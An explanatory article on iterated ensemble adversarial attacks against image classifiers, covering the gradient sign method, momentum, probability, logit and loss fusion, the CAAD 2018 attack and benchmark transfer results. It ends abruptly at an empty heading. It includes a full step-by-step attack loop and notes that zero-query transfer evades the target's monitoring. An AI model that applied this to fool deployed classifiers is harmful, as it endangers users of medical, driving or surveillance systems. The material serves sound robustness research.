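# Iterated ensemble attacks and their transfer to unseen image classifiers

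## What adversarial images are and what it means for them to transfer

An iterated ensemble attack alters a picture so that image classifiers give it the wrong label. The attacker changes the picture in many small steps, using several classifiers that they can inspect, and then submits the result to one that they cannot. Image classifiers assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories, and *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) lists medical diagnosis, autonomous driving and surveillance among their uses. Developers can also use the attack to test a classifier before release.

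An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. The classifier under attack is the target model, and the attacker cannot see its parameters. The attacker therefore computes the changes using surrogate models, which are classifiers the attacker can inspect fully. An adversarial example transfers if it was computed only on surrogate models and the target model also mislabels it.

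### From pixels to a gradient

A digital photograph is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 255, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses test images of 224 by 224 pixels, so each list has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 entries. A neural network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's output and applies a simple function to them. The weights are the network's parameters, and *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes them as holding what the network has learned in training.

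The last stage produces one number per category, the raw class score or logit. Logits have no fixed scale and can be negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that are positive and add up to one. For category k with logit zₖ,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network with three categories gives a photograph of a cat the logits 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship. The probabilities come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the label is the category with the highest one, "cat". The loss measures how badly this output fits the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which the teaching notes *Linear Classifier* (2019) define as the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct category:

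L = −log p(correct label)

Here the loss is 0.41. If a change to the picture moves the logits to 0.5 for cat and 2 for dog, the probability of "cat" drops to 0.16, the loss rises to 1.81 and the label becomes "dog". Logits, probabilities and loss carry different information. For instance, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. An attack on several networks therefore depends on which of the three the attacker averages across them.

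Training computes how the loss changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and compute how the loss changes with each colour value in the image. This is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and it has one entry per colour value. A positive entry means that raising that value raises the loss, a negative entry means that lowering it does, and the size of the entry shows how steeply the loss changes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that backpropagation, which training also uses, computes the gradient efficiently by working backwards from the loss to the input.

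Goodfellow and colleagues explain why tiny changes can be enough by using a simple classifier whose score is a weighted sum of its n inputs. If every input moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the change to each input stays the same size. With invented but modest figures of 0.001 for the average weight and a change of 0.063 to each of 150,528 colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1, the score moves by about 9.5. In the example above, the cat led the dog by only 1. Random noise of the same strength has very little effect because its effects on the score mostly cancel out.

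Deep networks are nonlinear, so the gradient describes the slope only at one particular image and becomes less reliable as the image changes. Computing the gradient also requires the network's weights, which the owner of a private model does not share.

### The perturbation budget

With no limit on the changes the task would be trivial, since the attacker could swap the cat for a photograph of a ship. Most work on transfer sets the limit with the ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") norm, which looks only at the largest change to any single colour value. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the rule is

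maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

and ε is the perturbation budget. With ε = 16/255, each colour value may move by at most 16 of the 255 steps on its scale. A red value of 120 can end anywhere from 104 to 136. One of 5 can end anywhere from 0 to 21, because no value can leave the scale. All 150,528 values may use their full allowance at once. Notation varies: Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, rescale the colours to run from 0 to 1 and write 16/255, while Awad and colleagues count in whole steps and write 16. The budget is the same.

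Wang and colleagues call a limit of 16/255 common practice, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also treats it as the usual protocol for attacks that seek any wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues originally based the idea of a limit on changes of less than one step in 255, which are too small for the camera or the file format to record, so no classifier has reason to react to them. Sixteen steps is a generous limit, about 6% of the scale, so the original argument does not cover it, and the limit does not ensure that a viewer will miss the change. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* adds stricter protocols to curb overestimates caused by sheer distortion, and allows only 4/255 in one of its comparisons.

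Older work sometimes measured the size of the changes differently. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) used root mean square deviation, a kind of average over all colour values, and ran many of its attacks at around 23 on the 0-to-255 scale. An image within the modern budget of 16 can never exceed 16 on that measure, so these attacks could change images more, and a direct comparison of success rates would favour them.

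### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's parameters and computes its gradient directly. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also includes knowledge of the training data in its definition. It justifies such strong assumptions as a way to test a system against the worst possible adversary.

A black-box attacker cannot access the target's parameters or gradients, but may still be able to send it images and see its outputs. Query-based attacks repeatedly submit an image, observe the output and adjust the image. Score-based versions use the logits or confidence scores, while decision-based versions use only the final label. With enough queries, the attacker can estimate the target's gradient. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) cites ZOO, a well-known method that does this by comparing the model's outputs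 on slightly different inputs.

In a transfer attack, the attacker generates the image using only surrogate models and sends the target nothing until the image is finished. Awad and colleagues state this condition as zero queries to the target during generation. Kurakin and colleagues call the same situation "black box without probing".

*Contract And Conquer* (2026) stresses that transfer attacks are not guaranteed to succeed on the target, though it finds the same fault in known black-box methods generally. An attacker who can query the target can at least see whether the attack is making progress. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) says that an attacker who trains a surrogate on independent data depends partly on luck, whereas one who trains it to imitate the target can improve the odds with more effort.

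Attackers in "black box" experiments can also know more than the term suggests. Laboratory studies often use surrogates and targets that were both trained on ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. NIST uses "gray-box" for attacks that assume something between full knowledge and none, and it lists access to data distributed like the target's training data among their common assumptions. Much of the published evidence on transfer is gray-box by that standard. A private model with its own training data and categories may well be harder to attack.

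All these settings assume that the attacker controls the exact pixel values the target receives, as when someone uploads an image file to a web service. An attacker who alters a road sign lacks this control, because distance, angle and light change the values the camera records.

### Counting success

An untargeted attack succeeds when the target model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives the wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, called the target class. For example, a targeted attack meant to make the model label a cat as "ship" fails if the model labels it "dog".

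The attack success rate is the share of adversarial images that achieve the attack's aim on a given model. For N images with correct labels yᵢ and target classes tᵢ, and a target model f,

untargeted success rate = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

targeted success rate = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = tᵢ]

where the bracket contributes 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Say a model mislabels 620 of 1,000 adversarial images, and 90 of those 620 receive the target class. The untargeted rate is 62% and the targeted rate 9%. For a given set of images the targeted rate can never be the higher of the two.

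Studies apply this formula differently, including in how they treat images that a classifier mislabels before any attack. If these count as successes, a model that mislabels a fifth of clean photographs would show an untargeted success rate of 20% under no attack. Liu and colleagues avoid this by keeping only images that all their models classify correctly, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* applies the same filter to its 500 samples. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) instead counts every image whose predicted label changes under attack, even if the change corrects a mistake.

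Some papers report the model's remaining accuracy on adversarial images, where a lower number means a stronger attack. Subtracting it from 100% gives the untargeted success rate. Averages over several target models can also hide weak results on individual models. Kurakin and colleagues scored attacks by their average over many target models and images, but separately calculated how each untargeted attack did against the model that resisted it best. An attack that fools most models but fails completely on one can have a high average and still score zero on the second measure. Neither figure fully measures the risk to a single private classifier.

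### Architectures and defences

Most of the experiments use two families of network. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet, VGG and Inception, slide small filters across the image. By design, every layer combines values from neighbouring positions and treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears.

Vision transformers, as described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cut an image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and turn each patch into a vector of numbers. At that size, a 224-by-224 image yields 196 patches. An operation called self-attention then combines information from all the patches at once, however far apart they are. The design builds in very little information about two-dimensional space, so the network has to learn from the training data how the patches relate to one another. The two families can thus reach the same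 label by quite different computations, which is a reason not to take transfer between them for granted.

Two defences also recur. Adversarial training trains a classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels, to keep its loss low even for the worst change within the budget. A classifier that resists attack, usually because of such training, is called a robust model. Purification cleans an image by filtering, compression or a generative model before the classifier processes it.

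### How researchers found transfer

Adversarial inputs are older than deep learning, and NIST traces examples against simple spam filters to 2004. It credits Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues with independently finding, in 2013, an effective way to generate adversarial inputs by following gradients. Szegedy's group also noticed that images computed to mislead one neural network misled others with a different number of layers, and even networks trained on different images. According to Liu and colleagues, this was the first examination of transfer, and it covered only MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits.

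Goodfellow and colleagues also observed in 2014 that models that mislabel the same adversarial image often agree on the wrong label. Unrelated quirks in each network would be unlikely to produce this agreement. They proposed that networks behave in a largely linear way and learn similar weights when they learn the same task, so changing an image in a direction that raises one network's loss tends to raise another's. Liu and colleagues rejected this explanation for larger networks trained on ImageNet, and at that point the phenomenon was better established than any theory of it.

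Early in 2016 Papernot and colleagues used transfer to attack a network whose internals they could not see, hosted by the online service MetaMind. They sent it artificial images, trained a substitute network on the labels it returned, and computed their adversarial examples on the substitute. The attack therefore combined queries with transfer. NIST describes the queries as score-based, but the paper states explicitly that the attackers saw only labels. A second paper from Papernot and colleagues that year extended the study of transfer beyond neural networks to decision trees and other techniques. It argued that transfer greatly reduces what an attacker has to know, because a substitute that performs the same task may be enough. Later in 2016 Liu and colleagues studied transfer on ImageNet, asked for the first time whether a wrong label chosen by the attacker would transfer too, and computed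 adversarial images on several models together.

Owners of private models can withhold the parameters, which denies an attacker the gradient. They can also watch the traffic for attacks that query the model, since a large number of queries is easy to detect, as Papernot and colleagues acknowledge. A transfer attack that uses no queries avoids both obstacles, and the operator sees nothing of it until a single finished image arrives among ordinary uploads. Kurakin and colleagues make a related point about defences that make the gradient useless but leave the boundaries between categories roughly where they were. Such a defence can stop an attacker who works on the model directly, but an image computed on another network can still cross those boundaries.

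## How the attack works, step by step

The simplest attack computes a surrogate's gradient once and moves every colour value as far as the budget allows. An iterated ensemble attack repeats this process in smaller steps, using gradients from several models.

### One step

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method in 2014. For an image x with correct label y, it produces

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

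The sign function replaces each entry of the surrogate's gradient ∇ₓL with +1, −1 or 0, so gradients of 0.9 and 0.0001 have the same effect. The size of the move is set by ε. With ε = 16, a red value of 120 goes to 136 if its gradient is positive and to 104 if it is negative.

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size, because the ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each colour value separately. For small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum, over all colour values, of the gradient times the change. Changing one value less does not allow a larger change to another, so this sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient. This is exactly the most damaging change within the budget for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two categories, but only an approximation for a deep network.

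A targeted attack puts the target class t in place of the correct label and reverses the sign:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

The loss now measures how far the model is from giving the target class, and the attacker lowers it.

One step rarely reaches a class that the attacker chose in advance, and a map that Liu and colleagues drew in 2016 suggests why. They shifted one photograph along a network's gradient and along a random direction, and recorded the labels that five networks gave it. Across the whole map, each network gave at most 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, so a single line through it will seldom meet the chosen class. The gradient also changed a lot over these distances. Even the direction that at first made the correct label more probable led out of the correctly labeled region sooner than the random direction did.

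### Many small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, applied the fast method repeatedly with a small step size α, computing a new gradient each time. Starting from x₀ = x, step n + 1 is

xₙ₊₁ = Clip{xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₙ, y))}

The clipping function returns any value that has gone too far to the edge of the budget. For colour value i, it is

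Clip(x′ᵢ) = min(255, xᵢ + ε, max(0, xᵢ − ε, x′ᵢ))

The limit applies to the total change from the original image, not to the change from the previous step. A red value that started at 120 and has reached 136 stays there if the next step would take it to 137, but it can still decrease if its gradient changes sign. The targeted version again uses t and a minus sign. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio targeted the category to which the model gave the lowest probability, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only change the predicted label from one breed of sled dog to another.

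They changed each value by 1 per step and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps. A budget of 16 gives 20 steps, four more than a value needs to reach the edge of the budget. Later work usually divides the budget evenly over T steps, so the step size is α = ε/T. With a budget of 16 and ten steps, each step is 1.6, and a value reaches the edge only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. A value that goes up seven times and down three times ends 6.4 above its starting point. No value can exceed the budget with this step size, though some may still need clipping at 0 or 255.

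For targeted attacks, Wang and colleagues keep the step size at 1.6 but run 300 steps. Without clipping, a pixel value could move as far as 480 from its start, so clipping matters throughout.

These settings are largely a convention. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024) note in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* that ten steps became the default after one influential paper used them. They found that success on unseen models depends noticeably on the number and size of the steps, and that the best choice differs between attacks. A comparison that uses the same ten steps for every attack can therefore favour some attacks over others.

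### Momentum

Repeated steps fit the image closely to the surrogate, which makes it very effective there but can make it less effective elsewhere. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compare this to overfitting, when a model learns its training data too closely to cope with new data. Their remedy is to let each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one:

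gₙ₊₁ = μ · gₙ + ∇ₓL(xₙ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₙ, y)‖₁

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + α · sign(gₙ₊₁)

The running total g starts at zero. The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The gradient's size varies between steps, and dividing by this sum keeps one very large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor μ controls how much of the previous total carries over to the next step. At μ = 0 the method reduces to the plain iterated attack, and at μ = 1 the total is the sum of all the rescaled gradients so far. Dong and colleagues got their best results with μ near 1.

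For example, a single colour value might have rescaled gradients of +3, +2, −1 and +2 over four steps. With a step size of 1.6, the plain attack moves the value up, up, down and up, so it ends 3.2 above its start. With μ = 1, the attack follows the running totals of the gradients, which are 3, 5, 4 and 6. These are all positive, so the value moves up four times and ends 6.4 above its start.

Dong and colleagues attribute the benefit of momentum to the shape of the regions that networks assign to each label. Different networks learn similar boundaries, but each also has small irregular pockets where it alone makes a mistake. A plain iterated attack can end up in such a pocket, while the steadier movement from momentum can carry the image past it. They support this by showing that successive changes to the image point in more similar directions when the attack uses momentum. They also offer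 a simpler explanation, that steadier movement makes the total change larger and that larger changes may transfer better. The example above shows how the total change can be larger within the same ε, so an equal budget does not rule out this explanation.

Researchers have varied the formula. For targeted attacks in a 2017 competition, Dong's team rounded the rescaled total to a whole number between −2 and 2 instead of taking its sign. Values with weak gradients then don't change, and those with strong gradients move twice as far as they would using the sign. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) blurs the gradient before taking its sign. This approximates averaging the gradient over copies of the image shifted by a few pixels. With shifts of up to 10 pixels each way, averaging would require 441 gradients,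 while the blur needs only one.

### Three ways to combine models

Liu and colleagues reasoned in 2016 that an image which misleads several models is more likely to mislead another. For a targeted attack on K surrogates, they looked for the image x′ that minimises

−log(Σₖ wₖ pₖ(t)) + λ · d(x, x′)

Here pₖ(t) is the probability that surrogate k assigns to the target class for x′, and the weights wₖ add up to one. The second term penalises distance from the original image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues used equal weights and set λ to zero, which removed the penalty. Their targeted images had a root mean square deviation of about 30, well above what a budget of 16 would permit.

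Later attacks drop the distance term and enforce the budget by clipping. They replace L in the iterated or momentum formula with a combined loss. The attacker can average the surrogates' outputs at three points in the calculation.

Probability fusion averages the probabilities and then takes the logarithm, as in the objective above:

L = −log(Σₖ wₖ pₖ(t))

Logit fusion averages the raw class scores, applies softmax to the averages, and computes the loss from the result:

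z = Σₖ wₖ zₖ, then L = −log softmax(z)ₜ

Loss fusion computes each surrogate's loss separately and averages the losses:

L = Σₖ wₖ Lₖ = −Σₖ wₖ log pₖ(t)

The three rules are identical with one surrogate, but with several they weight the models differently as the attack proceeds, even if every wₖ is the same. Dong and colleagues proposed logit fusion in 2017, arguing that logits preserve finer detail about how a model ranks the categories.

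Researchers disagree about which rule the 2016 paper proposed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, say it averages losses, while Wang and colleagues say it averages probabilities. The formula in the 2016 paper supports Wang and colleagues.

The weights can differ between models. Dong's untargeted competition entry gave seven models equal weight and the eighth model a quarter of that weight, and some later methods adjust the weights during the attack.

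### The CAAD 2018 attack

*CAAD 2018*, by Liu, Zhang and Yu (2018; a different group from Liu and colleagues, 2016), describes a compact example of the whole method. The attack took fifth place in a competition for targeted attacks. It uses six ImageNet classifiers with equal weights. Four had ordinary training (Inception V3, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and Inception-ResNet V2), and the other two are adversarially trained versions of Inception V3 and Inception-ResNet V2. The robust Inception-ResNet V2 comes from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which trained it on adversarial examples computed on other models as well as on the network itself. Its developers released it publicly, so attackers could use it as a surrogate.

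Liu, Zhang and Yu start from probability fusion and object that it ties all the models together inside one logarithm, which makes the loss hard to optimise. They replace it using Jensen's inequality. The logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. A minus sign reverses the relation:

−log((1/K) Σₖ pₖ(t)) ≤ −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(t)

The left side is the probability-fusion loss and the right side is the loss-fusion loss, so lowering the loss-fusion loss lowers an upper bound on the probability-fusion loss. The gradient of the loss-fusion loss is the average of the surrogates' own gradients, so each model's gradient can be computed separately.

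The inequality alone does not justify minimising the right side. A stronger reason is that the probability-fusion loss can be low while one model still resists completely. Suppose five of the six models give the target class a probability of 1 and the sixth gives it 0. The average is 5/6, and the probability-fusion loss is only 0.18. The loss-fusion loss is infinite, so an attacker who uses it cannot overlook the sixth model.

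### A worked example with two models

Suppose a targeted attack is partly done. The first surrogate gives the target class a probability of 0.9, and the second gives it 0.01.

Probability fusion averages the two models' probabilities, 0.9 and 0.01, to 0.455, so the loss is −log 0.455 = 0.79. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the two models' log-probabilities. Each model's weight is its probability divided by the sum of the two, so the first model gets 0.9/0.91 = 98.9% and the second gets 1.1%. The attack thus gives 90 times as much weight to the model it has already fooled as to the one it has not.

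Loss fusion averages −log 0.9 = 0.11 and −log 0.01 = 4.61, which gives 2.36. Its weights on the two log-probability gradients are equal.

A model's effect depends on its log-probability gradient as well as its weight, and that gradient is already small for a model that gives the target class a probability of 0.9. The "push" in the table includes both factors, assuming that each model has only two categories, the target class and the correct one. It is the rate at which the combined loss falls as a model's target logit rises relative to its other logit.

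| Rule | Combined loss | Push on the model at 0.9 | Push on the model at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability fusion | 0.79 | 0.099 | 0.011 |
| Logit fusion | 1.46 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| Loss fusion | 2.36 | 0.050 | 0.495 |

Probability fusion gives about nine times as much weight to the model that already predicts the target class. Loss fusion gives about ten times as much weight to the model that does not yet predict it, and logit fusion weights the two equally.

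For an untargeted attack, the advantage reverses. Let 0.9 and 0.01 now be the probabilities of the correct label, which the attacker wants to lower. Probability fusion concentrates on the model at 0.9, which still gives the correct label. Loss fusion concentrates mostly on the model at 0.01, which already gives a wrong label, because that model's loss can keep growing without limit. Jensen's inequality does not justify loss fusion here, because raising an upper bound does not guarantee that the quantity it bounds also rises.

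Early tests fit this pattern. Kurakin and colleagues describe a 2017 competition entry in which loss fusion beat probability fusion for targeted attacks. In untargeted tests by Dong and colleagues, logit fusion did best, and loss fusion usually did slightly worse than probability fusion. *QFA2SR* (2023), a paper on attacks on speaker recognition, also describes how equal weights concentrate the effort on models with large losses. In its tests, loss fusion sometimes transferred less well than an attack on a single model.

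### Switching off models that no longer resist

The CAAD 2018 attack adds a switch to the iterated formula:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip{xₙ − α · sign((1/K) Σₖ δₙₖ ∇ₓLₖ(xₙ, t))}

The switch δₙₖ is 1 if surrogate k takes part in the current step and 0 otherwise. The attacker can set these values in advance, or check each model's loss as the attack runs and leave out any model whose loss is small enough. The update has no momentum term. Dividing by K does not change the step, because dividing by a positive number does not change the sign.

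Liu, Zhang and Yu introduce the switch for cases where computing time is short. They plot success against the number of steps for three models, and the attack needs more steps to reach a high success rate on the adversarially trained model than on a normal one. In Sangxia Huang's entry to the 2017 competition, untargeted attacks on undefended networks typically succeeded within three or four steps, while attacks on adversarially trained networks took longer. Huang also found little benefit in keeping undefended networks in the later steps once they had been fooled.

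Under loss fusion, the switch probably changes the direction of a targeted attack very little. A model that gives the target class a probability of 0.99 has a push of only 0.01 before averaging, so dropping that model mainly saves computation. However, later steps aimed at the remaining models can undo the attack's success on a dropped model. If the attacker checks the losses at every step, the dropped model rejoins the attack once its loss rises, but a fixed schedule does not correct for this.

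Most of this design is older than the 2018 paper. Kurakin and colleagues' report on the 2017 competition describes an entry by a team called FatFingers with the same Jensen step, the same switch and the same finding about adversarially trained models. Huang's equally weighted ensemble contained all six classifiers plus Xception. The 2018 paper does not cite that report. It also gives no perturbation budget, step size, number of steps or threshold for a "small enough" loss, so nobody can reproduce the attack exactly from the description. Liu, Zhang and Yu conclude that more models or more steps would easily strengthen the attack, but they report no test of this on unseen models.

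### When one gradient outvotes two

When the attack averages gradients, one model's large gradient can outweigh smaller opposing gradients from the others. Suppose three surrogates are still active in a targeted attack, and their gradients for a particular colour value are +0.9, −0.2 and −0.3. The average is about +0.13 and its sign is +1, so the attack lowers the value by α. That reduces the first model's loss but raises the loss of the other two. If the attacker took the signs before averaging, they would be +1, −1 and −1, so the average would be negative and the attack would raise the value.

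Averaging the gradients is reasonable if the aim is to reduce the total loss, since the first model's loss falls by more than the other two models' losses rise combined. Averaging is harder to defend if the first model's gradient is large for an incidental reason, such as logits on a larger scale. The division in the momentum formula does not correct this, because it rescales the gradient after the models have been combined. An attacker could rescale each model's gradient separately before averaging them.

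The 2016 attack by Liu and colleagues similarly computed one Adam update per surrogate and added the updates together. Adam is a standard optimiser that adapts its step to the recent size of each gradient entry, so this tends to even out differences in gradient size between models.

Such conflicts are very common. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet models are nearly at right angles to one another. Yang and colleagues compared the signs of the gradients in an ensemble of three models and found an average similarity of 0.006, on a scale from −1 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement). This means that two models agree on the direction for only about 50.3% of colour values, barely above chance. No single step can therefore follow every surrogate's gradient at every pixel, and the fusion rule has to resolve a very large number of disagreements.

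### Computing cost

Each step requires one forward pass through every active surrogate to get its output and one backward pass to get its gradient. The one-step attack on a single model therefore needs one pair of passes per image. With six models, an attack needs 60 pairs for ten steps and 1,800 for the 300 steps common in targeted attacks. Additions such as variance tuning, which steadies the gradient by sampling nearby images, can multiply this further. Its usual settings add 20 more gradients per model at every step.

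Yang and colleagues say that using 20 models per step takes five times the computing time and memory of using four, and that most studies use fewer than five. The 2017 competition also had a time limit of 500 seconds for each batch of 100 images, or five seconds per image. FatFingers used a median of 493 seconds, which helps explain the switch. A fixed schedule skips both the forward and backward passes for a model that is switched off. Checking the loss during the attack still requires the forward pass, so it saves only the backward one.

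The fusion rule also affects memory use. With loss fusion, the attacker can run one surrogate forward and backward, keep its gradient, and free the rest of the memory before running the next. Probability fusion allows the same, because the attacker can add up the gradients of the models' target-class probabilities one model at a time and divide by the combined probability at the end. Logit fusion applies the softmax to the average of the models' logits, so the attacker must compute every model's logits before starting any backward pass. This means either keeping all the models' intermediate results in memory or recomputing them.

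Another way to reduce computation is to use different models at different steps. *BlackboxBench* (2023) describes a "longitudinal" ensemble that attacks only one surrogate per step. Yang and colleagues pick four models at random from a pool of 20 at each step, so each step takes only as much computation as attacking four models. Over ten steps, each model in the pool has about an 89% chance of being used at least once.

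### The whole loop

The loop below is a targeted attack with loss fusion, the 0/1 switch and momentum. Setting μ to 0 removes the momentum and gives the CAAD 2018 attack. An untargeted version uses the correct label instead of the target class, moves the colour values in the opposite direction, and switches off models whose loss has become large. An attacker who doesn't know the correct label can use a classifier's prediction on the original image, as Huang did.

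1. Choose the surrogates, the target class, the budget ε, the step size α, the number of steps T, the decay factor μ and the loss below which a model counts as fooled.
2. Copy the original image to make a working image, and set the running total g to zero for every colour value.
3. For each surrogate, resize a copy of the working image to the dimensions the model requires, run the model forward, and compute its loss for the target class.
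4. Switch off every surrogate whose loss is below the threshold, for this step only. If none remains, go to step 10.
5. Run each remaining surrogate backward, including the resizing, to obtain the gradient of its loss with respect to the working image.
6. Average these gradients, and divide the result by the sum of the absolute values of its entries.
7. Multiply g by μ and add the result of step 6.
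8. Lower each colour value by α where g is positive, and raise it by α where g is negative.
9. Clip every value to within ε of the original image and to the range from 0 to 255. If fewer than T steps are complete, return to step 3.
10. Round the values to whole numbers, save the image, and submit it to the target model.

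## Laboratory tests of more steps and more models

Adding steps or surrogate models to an attack increases its computing time. To measure the benefit, researchers attack target models they hold themselves, so they can count the models' mistakes exactly. In such tests, more surrogates usually improve transfer, while more steps can improve or reduce it, depending on how the attack uses them.

### Ten steps against one

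In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran many attacks under the same conditions, using 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255 and, for most attacks, a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives untargeted success rates in per cent for one step of 16/255 and for ten steps of 1.6/255, with and without momentum.

| Model | One step | Ten plain steps | Ten steps with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
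| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 49.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 57.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2 | 33.6 | 53.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 | 37.4 |
| ViT | 11.9 | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| PiT | 14.1 | 11.7 | 22.5 |
| Visformer | 18.7 | 14.4 | 26.2 |
| Swin | 19.4 | 15.7 | 28.1 |

Compared with a single step, ten steps without momentum doubled the success rate on the surrogate but lowered it on all seven unseen networks. With momentum, ten steps beat a single step on the unseen networks, but only by about 3 to 9 percentage points, and they took ten times the computation.

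Plain iteration does no better than a single step when the attack uses several surrogates. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked four surrogates together, two small transformers and two convolutional networks, with a budget of 8/255. On nine other transformers, the success rate was 20.1% for one step, 20.3% for plain iteration and 39.3% for iteration with momentum. On eight other convolutional networks, the rates were 31.5%, 27.6% and 46.3%. Momentum made more difference than in the single-surrogate test.

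### Overfitting to the surrogate

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of plain iteration to overfitting, as Dong and colleagues had done in 2017.

In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared the gradients from different steps of the same attack. Without momentum, the gradients had a similarity close to zero, so the steps went in nearly unrelated directions. The team considers this randomness a main cause of the overfitting. With momentum, the similarity rose within a few steps and then levelled off.

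Steps in unrelated directions also partly cancel, which makes the total change smaller. A single step moves almost every colour value by the full 16. If each of ten steps went up or down at random, a value would end up only about 3.9 from its start on average. This fits Dong and colleagues' simpler explanation that larger total changes may transfer better, but the size of the change is probably not the only factor. If it were, larger steps should have helped. Wang, Chen and colleagues also multiplied the step size by two and by ten, and they report that larger steps easily lead to overfitting.

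Their own remedy is to use some extra steps for a trial run. The attacker runs the momentum attack for a few steps, then discards the altered image and starts again from the original, keeping the running total of gradients. In the 2026 benchmark, this raised the success rate from 57.9% to 72.6% on VGG-16 and from 28.1% to 36.3% on Swin. Extra steps can therefore help considerably when they improve the direction of the attack.

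The conventional ten steps can also be too few. *LGV* (2022), a paper on deriving better surrogates from one trained network, found that plain untargeted iterative attacks on an ordinary surrogate transferred best at around 50 steps for all eight targets. With the improved surrogate, success on two Inception networks was already falling by then. Transfer from the ordinary surrogate would not have kept rising for so long if every step after the first made overfitting worse. The best number of steps evidently depends on the surrogate and the target, and an attacker who cannot query the target has no direct way to find it.

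### Why targeted attacks need hundreds of steps

Early work on targeted transfer mostly used the same step counts as untargeted attacks. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) showed that this made targeted transfer look harder than it is. Untargeted attacks levelled off after a few steps, while targeted ones were still improving at the usual limit of 20. A ranking of targeted attacks at 20 steps may therefore change if they run longer.

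*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports targeted success rates for the same attack after 20, 100 and 300 steps, averaged over five runs on 1,000 images. Between one pair of convolutional networks, the rates were 31.4%, 64.0% and 71.8%. Between a harder pair they were 2.3%, 6.6% and 7.5%, so the attack still rarely succeeded after 300 steps. For both pairs, the rate at 20 steps was less than half the rate at 300, and the last 200 steps added less than the 80 before them.

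The number of steps also interacts with the loss. For a target class with logit zₜ and probability pₜ, Zhao and colleagues compare the cross-entropy loss with a plain logit loss, −zₜ:

- cross-entropy: ∂L/∂zₜ = pₜ − 1
- logit loss: ∂L/∂zₜ = −1

When the surrogate gives the target class a probability of 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient has shrunk to a hundredth of its maximum, while the gradient of the logit loss stays the same size however confident the surrogate is. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is why attacks with the logit loss continue to improve over hundreds of steps.

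Shrinking gradients cannot fully explain the difference. With a single surrogate, the sign function discards the gradient's size, so a gradient a hundred times smaller produces the same step until rounding errors interfere. The gradients of the two losses also point in different directions. Cross-entropy raises the target class's score relative to those of its current closest rivals on the surrogate, while the logit loss just raises the target's score. Shrinkage does matter with several surrogates, because the attacker averages the gradients before taking the sign.

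More steps are not enough by themselves to make targeted attacks transfer well. Zhao and colleagues found that adding momentum alone made little difference to the poor targeted transfer. They argue that momentum can steady the attack's direction but cannot aim it more accurately at one class out of a thousand. Randomly resizing and padding the image before each gradient calculation improved transfer substantially, because the changes then have to work on many versions of the image, and each further step supplies another version.

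### The first test on a held-out model

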